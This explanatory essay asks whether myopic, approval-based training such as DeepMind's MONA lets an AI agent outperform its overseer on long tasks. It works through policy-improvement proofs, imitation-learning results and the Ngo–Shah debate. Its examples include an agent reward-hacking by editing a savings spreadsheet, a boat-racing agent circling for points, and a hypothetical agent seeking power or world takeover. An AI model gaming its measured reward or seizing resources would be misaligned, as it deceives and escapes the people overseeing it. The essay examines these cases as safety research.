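# Can myopic training objectives let an AI system outperform its overseer on long-horizon tasks?

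## Short-sighted objectives, overseers and what outperforming one means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that train an AI system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, something gives the action a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. A myopic, or short-sighted, objective scores each action as the agent takes it and never revises the score based on what happens next. An agent can still learn long tasks this way, provided that whoever gives the scores (the overseer) can tell in advance which actions will lead to good results. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such an agent can become better at those tasks than its overseer.

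Suppose a company's purchasing agent is an AI system that emails a supplier to ask for better terms on a contract that expires next quarter. The two sides negotiate and sign at a new price six weeks after the first email. The company can wait six weeks and score the email by that price, or the purchasing manager can read the draft before the agent sends it, predict how the supplier will react, and score the email on that prediction.

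Scoring by result requires the manager only to recognise a good price, and the training algorithm finds which emails led to it. But the algorithm reinforces anything that led to a high score, which might include an early edit to the spreadsheet that records the savings. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent gets a high score by behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. Under scoring by forecast, the manager scores the edit on the day it is made, based on how it looks then, so it earns nothing for the inflated savings that appear six weeks later. However, he now has to know on the first morning which opening will work on this supplier, and if his ideas about negotiation are wrong, the agent learns them.

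### The two objectives in words and symbols

The basic terms come from the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step the agent is in a state, s (the mailbox as it stands this morning), and takes an action, a (sending a particular email). A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The reward, r(s, a), is the score for a single step. The value, V(s), is the total reward expected from state s onwards if the agent follows a given policy. The action value, Qπ(s, a), is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The first email to the supplier may earn no reward that day but have a large action value, because it leads to a good contract later.

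A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ. If the agent takes one step a day and γ is 0.99, a contract worth 100 that arrives after 42 days adds about 66 to the action value of the first email, but if γ is 0 it adds nothing.

Ordinary RL looks for the policy that collects the most discounted reward over the whole task. In each state this comes to

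π(s) = argmaxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where argmaxₐ picks out the action that makes the bracket largest, s′ is the state that follows, and E stands for the expected value, since the agent cannot be sure how the supplier will react. The second term does most of the work on a long task. It lets training carry the worth of the signed contract backwards, from the last round of haggling to the first email, without anybody having to explain why that email was a good one.

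The myopic objective has no second term:

π(s) = argmaxₐ M(s, a)

M(s, a) is the overseer's approval: his score for taking action a in state s, which he settles without waiting to see what follows. This is the same as setting γ to 0 and putting M in the place of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper whose title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, split the score in two:

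M(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the reward for what the action achieves at once, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The second part is foresight, and if it is missing the agent has no reason to prefer an email that pays off in six weeks to one that never does. (The paper keeps the word "approval" for rᴬ alone, but also remarks that in practice designers may produce one score and never separate the parts.)

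Both kinds of training can produce an agent that acts with foresight, but they differ in where the foresight comes from. In the blog post accompanying *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that a person puts into the reward from foresight that the algorithm gains through optimisation, by learning which actions lead to which outcomes. The myopic objective removes the second source.

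"Without waiting" means without waiting for the action's consequences; the overseer can think for as long as he likes. Farquhar and colleagues allow him to base a score on prediction markets or entire research projects, and the agent may argue for its proposal before he decides. He should not look up how the action turned out. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah relaxes this a little for agents that operate a computer. He would let the overseer see the screen that appears immediately after an action, since that seems safe and should prevent a lot of silly mistakes.

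There is also a middle ground. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps, counting the present one, whose rewards training credits to an action. The myopic objective has a horizon of one, and ordinary RL has a horizon that reaches to the end of the task. A designer could choose five, and let the overseer's foresight stand in for everything beyond the fifth step. This is a harder cut than a low discount factor makes. With discounting, the influence of later rewards fades gradually, whereas a fixed horizon counts the near ones heavily and rewards past the cut-off not at all. (With a horizon above one, they can still matter indirectly, because they shape what the agent does at the next few steps.)

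### What counts as one step

"Myopic" refers to time in the world, not to how long the agent thinks. Before sending one email, the agent may write fifty drafts, imagine the supplier's reply to each and discard all but one, and all of that counts as a single scored action. Two AI systems could even debate for a hundred rounds whether to send the email. The training is still myopic in this sense as long as the score doesn't depend on what the supplier actually does. Whether the agent itself ends up choosing actions for their long-term consequences is a separate question, and people call this property of the agent myopic or non-myopic cognition.

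Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to. In their programming experiment, a language model writes a set of tests in the first step and code to pass them in the second. Each step can contain up to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). They used a larger unit in an experiment with bidding agents, which learned from one whole auction at a time, however many rounds of bids it took. They left this experiment out of the main paper because the results were inconclusive.

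The designers choose the size of the step, which can be too small or too large. If every mouse click is a step, the purchasing manager has to say how much opening the address book contributes to a contract six weeks away, which isn't a reasonable thing to ask of anyone. Shah suggests that for computer use a step might contain something like a hundred such small actions. If one step covers the entire negotiation, the myopic objective no longer restricts anything, because the spreadsheet edit and the inflated savings fall inside the same step, and training can reward the combination just as ordinary RL would.

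Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. For weak agents, that step may be long. They concede that for agents far more capable than people, the limit could be tight and nobody knows where it lies.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described it in a 2014 essay now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh rarely has to give one. Christiano contrasted this with goal-directed agents, which pick actions by their expected effect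 on some objective. He thought that approval would be easier to specify and that mistakes in it would do less harm. He expected that if Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would become lackadaisical rather than adversarial.

Hugh should still rate one action higher than another if he expects it to turn out better. Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show why the size of the ratings matters too. Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. One remedy is for Hugh to approve of crossing only when Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. The other is to scale the ratings to the stakes. For example, driving onto a bridge that collapses could get −1,000, needless caution −1, and the right choice 0.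 Driving then averages −10 and staying put about −1, so Arthur stays put. To guide long tasks, approval scores have to reflect how good or bad the outcomes could be, as well as which option the overseer likes best.

Christiano listed three big concerns about his own proposal. The first was whether an approval-directed agent is generally as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether that would take an extremely powerful overseer. He called himself cautiously optimistic, but in 2020 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder and that its safety benefits are doubtful. The 2025 DeepMind paper turned the idea into a precise training objective, MONA, and tested it in three small settings. Shah says he got the idea from Christiano, directly or through his blog posts, and also through a colleague, Jonathan Uesato. He says the aim was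 to write it up rigorously and see whether the benefits appeared in practice. Christiano's 2014 proposal described how an agent decides, while MONA only fixes how training scores it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces one of the three experiments and tries out approval that a model has learned.

### Three standards the agent might exceed

"Better than the overseer" is ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about myopic training sometimes have different comparisons in mind. There are three worth keeping apart:

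- **(a)** What the overseer achieves when acting himself. This is the price that the purchasing manager would get if he wrote all the emails.
- **(b)** What the overseer can recognise as good. This is the price that would follow if, at every step, he could look through all the emails anyone might write and send the one he rated highest.
- **(c)** What ordinary RL would reach on the same task. This is the price that the agent would get after training on signed contracts.

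Standard (c) is the hardest to beat. Farquhar and colleagues say that, almost by definition, a MONA agent will earn less reward than one trained with ordinary RL, because only ordinary RL optimises the total. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they called it brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have marked it down, and a myopic agent would then have learned to avoid it. In Go, the recorded reward is for winning, which is also what people want, but in the purchasing office the two can differ. An agent that has learned to edit the spreadsheet beats every rival on recorded savings while the company pays more than before. So a myopic agent may earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary RL agent but do better on what the designers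 care about, as happened in one of the DeepMind experiments.

On (b), Christiano argues in the Arbital essay that an approval-directed agent's decisions can be no better than the lesser of the abilities of the agent, Arthur, and his overseer, Hugh, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, such an agent plays the moves that Hugh believes are good, which are often different from the moves that are good. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 reassessment, raises the same worry about frontier research, where an AI system inventing new nanotechnology will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never heard of, and so he cannot understand them well enough to approve them. An agent might still pass (b) by luck, or because it generalises well from what it was taught, but a myopic objective does not train it to do so.

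Standard (b) depends on how much help the overseer gets. With a week, two analysts and a written case from the agent, the purchasing manager can recognise good emails that he would miss in thirty seconds. Each addition raises the standard, and some of the optimism about myopic training is optimism about how far it can rise.

That leaves (a), where the case for the agent is strongest. The usual reason is that judging a plan tends to be easier than making one and carrying it out. A manager may well recognize the best of ten emails even if they could never have written it. Christiano gave further reasons why Hugh might do better by overseeing Arthur than by doing the job himself. Arthur can act on the rating Hugh would give if he had far longer to think than any real decision allows, or if he had computers and assistants that would be impractical to use on every email. Hugh can also rate very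 small choices. For example, he might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore, and let those choices determine the final move. Christiano expects that if Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, and Hugh would endorse each one after careful thought, the resulting system will be much smarter than Hugh.

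## How one-step optimisation can beat the overseer's own performance

An overseer who is better at recognising good actions than at coming up with them can train an agent to outperform him, even though the training optimises only one step ahead. A short and fairly old piece of mathematics explains why this works, why the improvement can stop well short of the agent's best possible performance, and what the overseer would have to predict to get the rest.

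### An example with two choices

Suppose the purchasing manager has a contract that is about to expire. He can renew it on the present terms (L), which saves the company £2,000 and ends the matter. Or he can ask the supplier to reopen the terms (R), and then either request the usual volume discount (a), which saves £3,000, or offer to sign for two years in return for a lower price (b), which saves £10,000.

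Working alone, the manager renews and saves 2. If a colleague reopened the terms for him, he would ask for the volume discount out of habit, because a two-year offer has never occurred to him. But when someone shows him a draft of that offer, he sees that it is worth 10.

Now the manager oversees an agent instead. He scores each action by the saving he would expect if he took over straight afterwards. Renewing scores 2. Reopening the terms scores 3, because he would go on to request the discount. Once the terms are open, requesting the discount scores 3 and making the two-year offer scores 10. The agent takes the highest-scoring action at each step, so it reopens the terms and then makes the two-year offer. It saves 10, five times what the manager would have saved.

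When the manager approved of reopening, he expected it to save only 1 more than renewing. The other 7 came later, when the agent drafted an offer he hadn't thought of. Ordinary RL would have credited the decision to reopen with the 10 it led to, but this training never did. The agent still saved the 10 because the manager already thought reopening was slightly better than renewing.

### Why the agent does no worse than its overseer

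The manager's scores in this example are the action values of his own policy, π:

M(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E Vπ(s′) = Qπ(s, a)

The example has no discounting, so γ is 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem C.4 of the MONA paper that an agent which maximises these scores gets at least as much measured reward as the overseer from every state.

The proof works by handing the task to the agent one action at a time. Suppose the agent takes only the first action and the manager does the rest. The agent picks the action with the highest Qπ, and the manager's own choice was one of the options, so the expected total can't be lower than if the manager had done everything. If the agent takes the first two actions, the same reasoning applies to the second, whatever state the first one led to, so the expected total is at least as high as when the agent took only one. Repeating this step until the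 agent does the whole task never lowers the expected total. This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in Sutton and Barto's textbook.

By the same theorem, switching to an action improves performance whenever Qπ(s, a) is greater than Vπ(s), that is, whenever the overseer correctly rates the action above what he would have done himself. The action doesn't have to be the best one available.

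A related identity gives the exact size of the gain. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use it under the name of the performance difference lemma. They work with costs, but in terms of reward it comes to

J(agent) − J(overseer) = Σₜ E[ Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vπ(sₜ) ]

where J is the expected total for the whole task and sₜ and aₜ are the states and actions on the agent's own path. In the contract example the sum is (3 − 2) + (10 − 3) = 8, which is the difference between 10 and 2.

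The agent's total gain over the overseer is the sum of its gains at each step, so it can grow with the length of the task even though training looks only one step ahead at a time. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and at every step the agent finds an action that the overseer correctly rates 1 point higher than his own continuation. The agent then finishes 40 points ahead of him.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider an overseer whose approval assumes the best possible continuation instead of his own. Reward plus approval then equals the optimal action value, Q\*(s, a), and the one-step agent is optimal (Theorem C.3). This follows from the usual definition of Q\*, since a policy that picks the action with the highest Q\* in every state is optimal. The scores already account for long-term consequences, so optimising over a longer horizon would not improve the policy. The paper treats this as an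 existence proof that MONA can find the best policy for any task if the approval is good enough. An overseer who could give such scores would have little left to learn about the task, although the agent could still outdo him by considering more options than he has time to read.

Imitation can't outperform the overseer in this way. An agent that copies the manager perfectly renews the contract and saves 2. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. An imitator learns only what the manager does, while a MONA agent also learns how he rates actions he doesn't take. If the manager had AI assistants, a copy of him could achieve more, but it would still only match the assisted manager.

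Theorem C.4 guarantees only that the agent does "at least as well" as the overseer. Sutton and Barto show that if picking the action with the highest Qπ brings no improvement in any state, then π was already optimal. So if the overseer is less than optimal but scores actions accurately, picking the highest-scoring action improves on the overseer's policy in at least one state, though the agent may never reach that state.

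### When the overseer scores the agent as if he were going to finish the job

If renewing the contract now saves 5 and the rest of the example is unchanged, the manager still scores reopening at 3, because he assumes he would then request the volume discount. The agent therefore renews and saves 5, the same amount he would have saved without it, although a saving of 10 was available. The agent may have learned during training that the two-year offer is the better move once the terms are open, but it doesn't reopen them, so it never uses this knowledge.

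| What renewing saves | What the manager assumes will follow R | Score for L | Score for R | Agent saves | Manager alone saves | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Option a | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | Option a | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | Option b | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The better plan now requires two departures from the manager's routine, and neither helps without the other. Reopening the terms and then asking for the usual discount saves 3, which is worse than renewing. Knowing about the two-year offer doesn't help someone who renews. When scores are based on the manager's own follow-up, optimisation selects a departure only if it improves the result when he carries on as usual afterwards.

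If he forecasts instead that the agent will make the two-year offer, reopening scores 10 and the agent reaches the optimum. In this example, a vague suspicion that the agent might have a better idea than his own is enough. If he puts the probability of the offer at p and expects the usual discount otherwise, reopening scores 3 + 7p, which exceeds 5 when p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

An overseer can score an action by predicting how he would complete the task himself, and reward it only if it would help him reach the goal. This is one of the safest kinds of approval, but Farquhar and colleagues think it is probably too conservative, because he cannot approve the first step of a plan unless he could carry out the entire plan himself. They expect that it will often be better for him to predict how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, without watching what it does next.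 Their two language-model experiments used this second kind of approval.

The gains therefore have two sources. An overseer who evaluates better than he acts can train an agent to beat him at individual choices. Further improvements depend on several good choices in a row, so to get them he must also predict that the agent will make the later ones. This is harder because he must forecast the behaviour of an agent that may be better at the job than he is.

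The manager can work up to it gradually. Once he has seen the agent propose the two-year offer a few times, he has no reason to keep assuming the volume discount. He raises his score for reopening, and the next round of training changes the agent's opening move. In effect, each round starts from the previous round's agent and tries to improve on it. RL textbooks call this policy iteration. Poupart (2025), in slides for a university course, proves that no round makes the policy worse, and that the process reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds if the numbers of states and actions are finite. In his four-state example, the starting policy is worth 0, 0, 10 and 10 from the four states. One round raises these values to 31.6, 38.6, 44.0 and 54.2, which are optimal, since the next round changes nothing.

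With perfect forecasts, one-step training could eventually match ordinary RL on the measured reward. But in each round the overseer has to predict what a stronger agent than the last will do, and at some stage the agent's best moves will be ones whose purpose he can't see, like AlphaGo's move 37. From then on he will score actions as if the agent were weaker than it is, like the manager who scores reopening at 3.

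### Learners that outperformed their teachers

Researchers in imitation learning faced these questions a decade before the MONA paper. They wanted to use an expert's help to train robots and language-processing programs that could outperform the expert.

Ross and Bagnell point out that penalising a learner whenever it disagrees with the expert could teach it to drive off a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert simply holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. Their remedy, an algorithm called AggreVaTe, scores actions by what they lead to under the expert. The current learner drives up to a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the journey. The action's score is how badly the rest of the journey goes. The algorithm retrains the learner on all the scores so far and repeats the process.

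These scores estimate the action values of the expert's own policy, as the manager's scores did when he assumed he would take over. Ross and Bagnell prove that after enough rounds the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T·ε, where T is the number of steps and ε measures how far the best policy available to the learner falls short of always picking the lowest-cost action. If the learner is flexible enough, ε is 0 and the learner at least matches the expert. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) point out in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that the learner can also outperform the expert, by one step's worth of improvement in each state.

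AggreVaTe usually gets its scores by having the expert finish the task, which a myopic overseer isn't supposed to do. Ross and Bagnell also allow the expert to estimate the scores. The result therefore supports the claim that one-step optimisation is enough once the scores exist, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a person could produce such scores by forecasting. Forecasting would save time, because a single score may otherwise take an entire run, as Ross and Bagnell concede.

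*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when the teacher is poor. One of its motivating cases is a busy website that uses an existing set of rules to lay out its landing page. A learner that ends up almost as good as those rules is useless, since the owners can keep the rules. The paper shows that scoring each action by how the task turns out when the teacher finishes it can produce a learner that would do far better if just one of its decisions were changed. The paper's counterexample has the same structure as the contract that saves 5 on renewal. When the teacher finishes the task, one opening action leads to a loss of 1 and the other to a slightly larger loss, so the learner takes the first. If the learner had finished the task itself, the other action would have led to a far smaller loss.

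Chang and colleagues fixed this with an algorithm called LOLS, in which the teacher finishes the task with some probability and the current learner finishes it otherwise. In the contract example, if the odds are even and the agent already knows about the two-year offer, reopening would score 6.5, the average of 3 and 10. That beats 5, so the agent reopens. Chang and colleagues prove that, up to a learning error, the learner ends up either close to the teacher's level with little to gain from changing any one decision, or substantially better than the teacher.

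They tested the idea on dependency parsing, in which a program reads a sentence from left to right and works out which word each word depends on. They compared three teachers: an optimal one, a mediocre one that chose well when the choice was obvious and arbitrarily otherwise, and a bad one that always chose an arbitrary legal move. The table gives the percentage of words the learner attached correctly after training in situations it had reached itself.

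| Teacher | Teacher finishes the task | Teacher or learner, at even odds | Learner finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the bad teacher, allowing for the learner's own continuation half the time raised the score by almost 14 percentage points, bringing it close to the score with the optimal teacher. With the optimal teacher it brought no benefit. In a second task, labelling words by part of speech, it lowered the score from 95.61 to 94.13 per cent. As the contract example would lead one to expect, assuming the overseer's own follow-up is fine if he is excellent, but does more harm the worse he is. However, a human overseer would have to forecast how well the learner would continue, whereas the program scored every parse against the correct answer.

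Chang and colleagues also show that doing this repeatedly can be impractical on long tasks. They construct a task in which the policy can respond only to how many steps it has taken, and an algorithm that changes one decision at a time needs a number of updates that grows as 2 to the power of the number of steps. The number is still finite, as in Poupart's proof. Their construction is a worst case, and they leave open which kinds of task avoid it.

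Sun and colleagues instead count the real rewards for k steps, then add an estimate of how the expert would do from there. This is AggreVaTe when k is 1 and ordinary RL when k has no limit. In the contract that saves 5 on renewal, a k of 2 is enough, because training credits reopening with the 10 that the two-year offer actually brings, and no one has to predict it. They prove that the worst-case shortfall from an imperfect estimate shrinks as k grows. They also made the point behind Theorem C.3 seven years before MONA, showing that a perfect estimate reduces the horizon the learner needs to one step.

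In their experiments on simulated control tasks, Sun and colleagues first trained an expert by ordinary RL, recorded its behaviour and fitted a value estimate to the recordings. The learner then had access only to this estimate. On Acrobot, which requires swinging up a two-jointed arm, horizons longer than one did much better than one-step training. On Mountain Car, one-step training did well on average. On four harder tasks with continuous movements, one-step training learned very little, and good results needed a horizon of roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the task. The researchers attribute this to the estimate, because the recordings covered only a small part of the situations that the learner could get into.

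Lengthening the horizon is therefore an alternative to better forecasting, but it removes some of the protection that made myopic training attractive, since an agent with a horizon of two can learn a two-step reward hack. It also doesn't always raise the reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a toy problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and ends with −91. The one-step agent does better only because the action that looks best immediately also happens to be best in the long run.

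*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts both AggreVaTe and LOLS to text generation with language models. It criticises the coin toss on theoretical grounds and replaces it with a schedule, in which training relies on the teacher's continuation for a set number of rounds and then switches to a version of PPO, a common RL algorithm. The teacher's judgement gives the learner a good start, but only the PPO stage is free to go well beyond the teacher, and that stage is not myopic.

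### What has to be true for the agent to gain

Above all, the overseer's approval has to be accurate in every state the agent visits, because the performance difference lemma adds up the scores along the agent's path. An agent that departs from the overseer's routine soon reaches situations the overseer knows little about. A manager who has renewed every contract for ten years has hardly any experience with reopened ones. If the supplier would take offence and withdraw the offer, the manager's score of 3 for reopening is wrong, and an agent that follows it does worse than the manager would have done by renewing. The errors needed to cancel the gain vary by task, but Theorem C.4 covers only an overseer who makes no errors.

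The overseer's mistakes only do harm when he overrates an action so much that the agent picks it. Adding the same amount to all the scores in one state changes nothing, because the agent only compares them with each other. Misjudging a poor action is also harmless, as long as the overseer still rates it below a good one.

The agent needs training in the states it will reach, as well as accurate scores. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the teacher never enters a certain state but would handle it perfectly, so he rightly gives full marks to the action that leads there. A learner that has trained only in the teacher's usual situations takes that action, reaches a state it has never practised in, and picks its next move at random. In one of their experiments, on classifying network intrusions with a bad teacher, the learner's average cost was 1.670 when it trained in situations the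 teacher had reached, with the teacher finishing the task. The average cost fell to 0.266 when the learner trained in situations it had reached itself.

RL normally trains an agent on its own actions, which partly solves this problem. An agent that settles early on renewing contracts will rarely have the terms open, so it may never try the two-year offer, and the manager can't approve of a draft he never sees. If he forecasts the offer before the agent has learned to make it, the agent reopens the terms, asks for the usual discount and saves 3 instead of 5. That mistake should at least correct itself, because the agent then gets plenty of practice at the later choice.

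Finally, the agent must be able to carry out the later steps that the overseer's scores assume. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with another cliff example. An expert driver takes a short, narrow road with a drop on either side, and a longer, safer road leads to the same place. No policy available to the learner can manage the narrow road, though some can manage the long one. The expert's scores favour the short road because he would finish it quickly, so the learner takes it and eventually drives off the edge. An overseer who scores each action as if he were about to take over will underrate the actions of an agent that is better than he is at the steps that follow, and overrate those of an agent that is worse.

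## How well the overseer has to predict outcomes

The proof that a one-step agent does at least as well as its overseer assumes that the overseer scores every action correctly. Ngo doubts that overseers can come close to scoring actions this accurately on the tasks that matter. He set out his case in 2020, and Shah, who later co-authored the MONA paper, replied at length. They agreed about a good deal, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about what an overseer is doing when approving of something.

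### Ngo's argument

Ngo's case that myopic training is uncompetitive comes down to five claims:

1. With a discount factor of 0, training never passes credit back from a later reward to an earlier action.
2. If the agent is to learn anything useful on a long task, the score for each action must therefore contain an estimate of how much the action will help many steps later.
3. To make that estimate, the overseer has to predict in advance all the mechanisms that he wants the agent to learn to use.
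4. He therefore has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.
5. Ordinary RL needs only someone who can recognise a good result, because the algorithm finds out which actions led to it.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. Under ordinary RL, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 without judging it, then reward the agent later, when a reply shows how well the email worked. AlphaGo needed only a program that could determine who had won. Ngo thinks the project would have taken years or decades longer if someone had first had to understand the advantages of each of AlphaGo's moves.

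He also thinks waiting for results is less of a burden than it sounds. He expects almost all ordinary RL to happen in simulation, where it is easy to run a task to the end. After that training, developers can reward a working agent for the effects of what it did a week or a month ago. Many effects show up within minutes, as when the agent tries the wrong approach and has to go back.

Ngo grants that the argument has less force for an agent that merely proposes high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. It would also weaken if ordinary RL turned out to be bad at tracing results back to the actions that caused them. On a task with 1,000 steps and one reward at the end, ordinary RL has to infer each action's contribution from that single reward, whereas a myopic overseer scores every action.

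### Shah's replies and Ngo's answers

Shah accepts that making people give approval would be a significant handicap if they could specify a correct reward instead, but he doesn't think they can. He also points out that either the agent or the overseer has to predict outcomes, since nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. In ordinary RL the agent makes the predictions, and Shah doesn't trust it to select what people would consider good. He would rather have the overseer make them, with help from the agent if necessary.

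Ngo agrees that plans lasting years or decades need some foresight whichever method developers use. But he sees no reason to ignore results that arrive sooner. He suggests a compromise called semi-myopia, in which the overseer scores each action after seeing how the whole task turned out. The supplier contract takes six weeks, which is well within the range where Ngo would wait for the results.

They disagree more sharply about whether approving of an action means forecasting its consequences. Shah says that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new to them. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with his organs, and he doubts that they do so by comparing outcomes. An overseer could approve of actions in the same way. Ngo replies that this works when everyone already knows what the agent should do and it only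 needs a nudge. He is interested in agents that find new strategies, which no one has habits for judging. To score such a strategy, the overseer would have to imagine the outcome and decide how good it is, and Ngo asks why the overseer shouldn't look at the actual outcome instead. He challenges defenders of myopia to explain how they would supervise an agent to a superhuman level at something like Go without either valuing outcomes or looking at them.

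Shah's answer is to use amplification or debate to make the overseer stronger than the agent. He concedes that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences, so he treats Ngo's claim that the overseer must be more capable as a requirement for the designers to meet. An agent weaker than such an overseer could still be superhuman and come up with strategies that the overseer could have found but didn't. Ngo said that he had also mainly been considering stronger overseers, and that the answer would depend on how amplification works in practice.

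Shah prefers approval mainly because, he argues, small errors in a reward function can make catastrophic behaviour score highly, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He mentions a boat-racing game in which an agent trained on the game's points went in circles instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah admits that a person giving rewards would probably have stopped it too, so his argument rests on the claim that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

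Ngo suspects that training on approval looks safe only because people imagine an overseer who doesn't forecast outcomes. Suppose an overseer approves of actions to the extent that he expects them to yield more berries. If he forecasts well, he will approve of acquiring power and resources, because these yield more berries. Shah replies that the overseer would disapprove once he saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect berries. Ngo answers that an equally watchful overseer could penalise the same behaviour under ordinary RL. Myopic training does force the overseer to keep watching, but Ngo doubts that anyone would do all that forecasting just to stay alert.

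### Recognising a good plan and making one

An overseer can know less than the agent about most things, as long as they rank the options correctly. The purchasing manager had never thought of a two-year offer, but he scored it correctly when he saw the draft. Ngo's claim that the overseer must foresee every mechanism is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Christiano has long held that checking work is much easier than doing it in virtually every field of research and development. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid. A team of engineers needs many years to build a website like Instagram, but testing it takes only a short time.

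These examples, however, all involve checking finished work, which is the kind of judgement ordinary RL requires. A checker can verify a completed Sudoku from the grid alone, but a myopic overseer has to judge a step before its results are known. Judging a draft email to a supplier, for example, involves predicting the supplier's reply, and judging the first week's code for Instagram involves predicting how well the site will run in three years. Making that prediction may be easier than writing the code, but the Sudoku example isn't evidence that it is.

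John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking something can be harder than making it, even when checking doesn't require predicting the future. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The writer can stick to simple programs he understands, while the checker has to handle any program he is given.

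One objection is that the checker can refuse anything unclear. A checker who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need very precise instruments to verify one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. An overseer can likewise give low scores to actions he can't follow. This is safer, but it also rules out good actions he can't follow, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

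Wentworth replies that refusing unclear cases doesn't help against someone who is searching for cases that only look clear. RL searches in much this way, though without any malice on the agent's part. It makes highly scored actions more likely, including those the overseer misjudged with complete confidence. Optimists answer that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI systems could help by looking for flaws, which is the idea behind debate. It is harder to be sure that no flaws remain, and an overseer needs some assurance of this before approving the first step of a long plan.

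In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the point to ordinary shopping. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice the faults, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. A commenter reports the opposite experience: when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers good ideas he hadn't noticed.

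If Wentworth is right, though, this counts against ordinary RL as well. He has used these products and still can't tell what is wrong with them. An agent that learned to design refrigerators from customers' ratings after a year of use would learn the same faults. Another of his examples favours the myopic overseer. A hundred workers build parts for an expensive one-off product, which works only if every part does. It fails, and the man who made the backup yellow connector widget still doesn't know whether he did his job properly. Ordinary RL could find out whose work was at fault by repeating the project many times and averaging the results, but that would be too expensive. An inspector who can judge each part separately doesn't need the repetitions.

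The overseer has to rank the agent's options accurately in the situations the agent gets into, but doesn't have to be more intelligent than the agent in general. The accuracy required depends on how the overseer's errors add up.

### How much error the agent can tolerate

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, also puts a limit on the damage that wrong scores can do.

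Take a task with T steps and no discounting, and let the description of each state include how many steps remain. Suppose first that the overseer tries to estimate the optimal action value, Q\*, and that his approval M is never wrong by more than ε. In some state the best action is b, but the agent picks a because it has the highest score. Then

Q\*(s, a) ≥ M(s, a) − ε ≥ M(s, b) − ε ≥ Q\*(s, b) − 2ε

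The first inequality holds because the overseer overrates a by at most ε, the second because the agent chose a over b, and the third because he underrates b by at most ε. One choice can therefore cost at most 2ε. The lemma adds up these costs along the agent's path:

J(best) − J(agent) = Σₜ E[ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 2εT

Now suppose that he estimates the action value of his own policy, Qπ, again to within ε. Write G(s) for the best one-step improvement available in state s, which is the highest Qπ(s, a) minus Vπ(s). By the same reasoning, the agent's choice captures at least G(s) − 2ε of this improvement, so

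J(agent) − J(overseer) ≥ Σₜ E[ G(sₜ) ] − 2εT

The agent is certain to beat the overseer if the best available improvement averages more than 2ε over the states on the agent's path.

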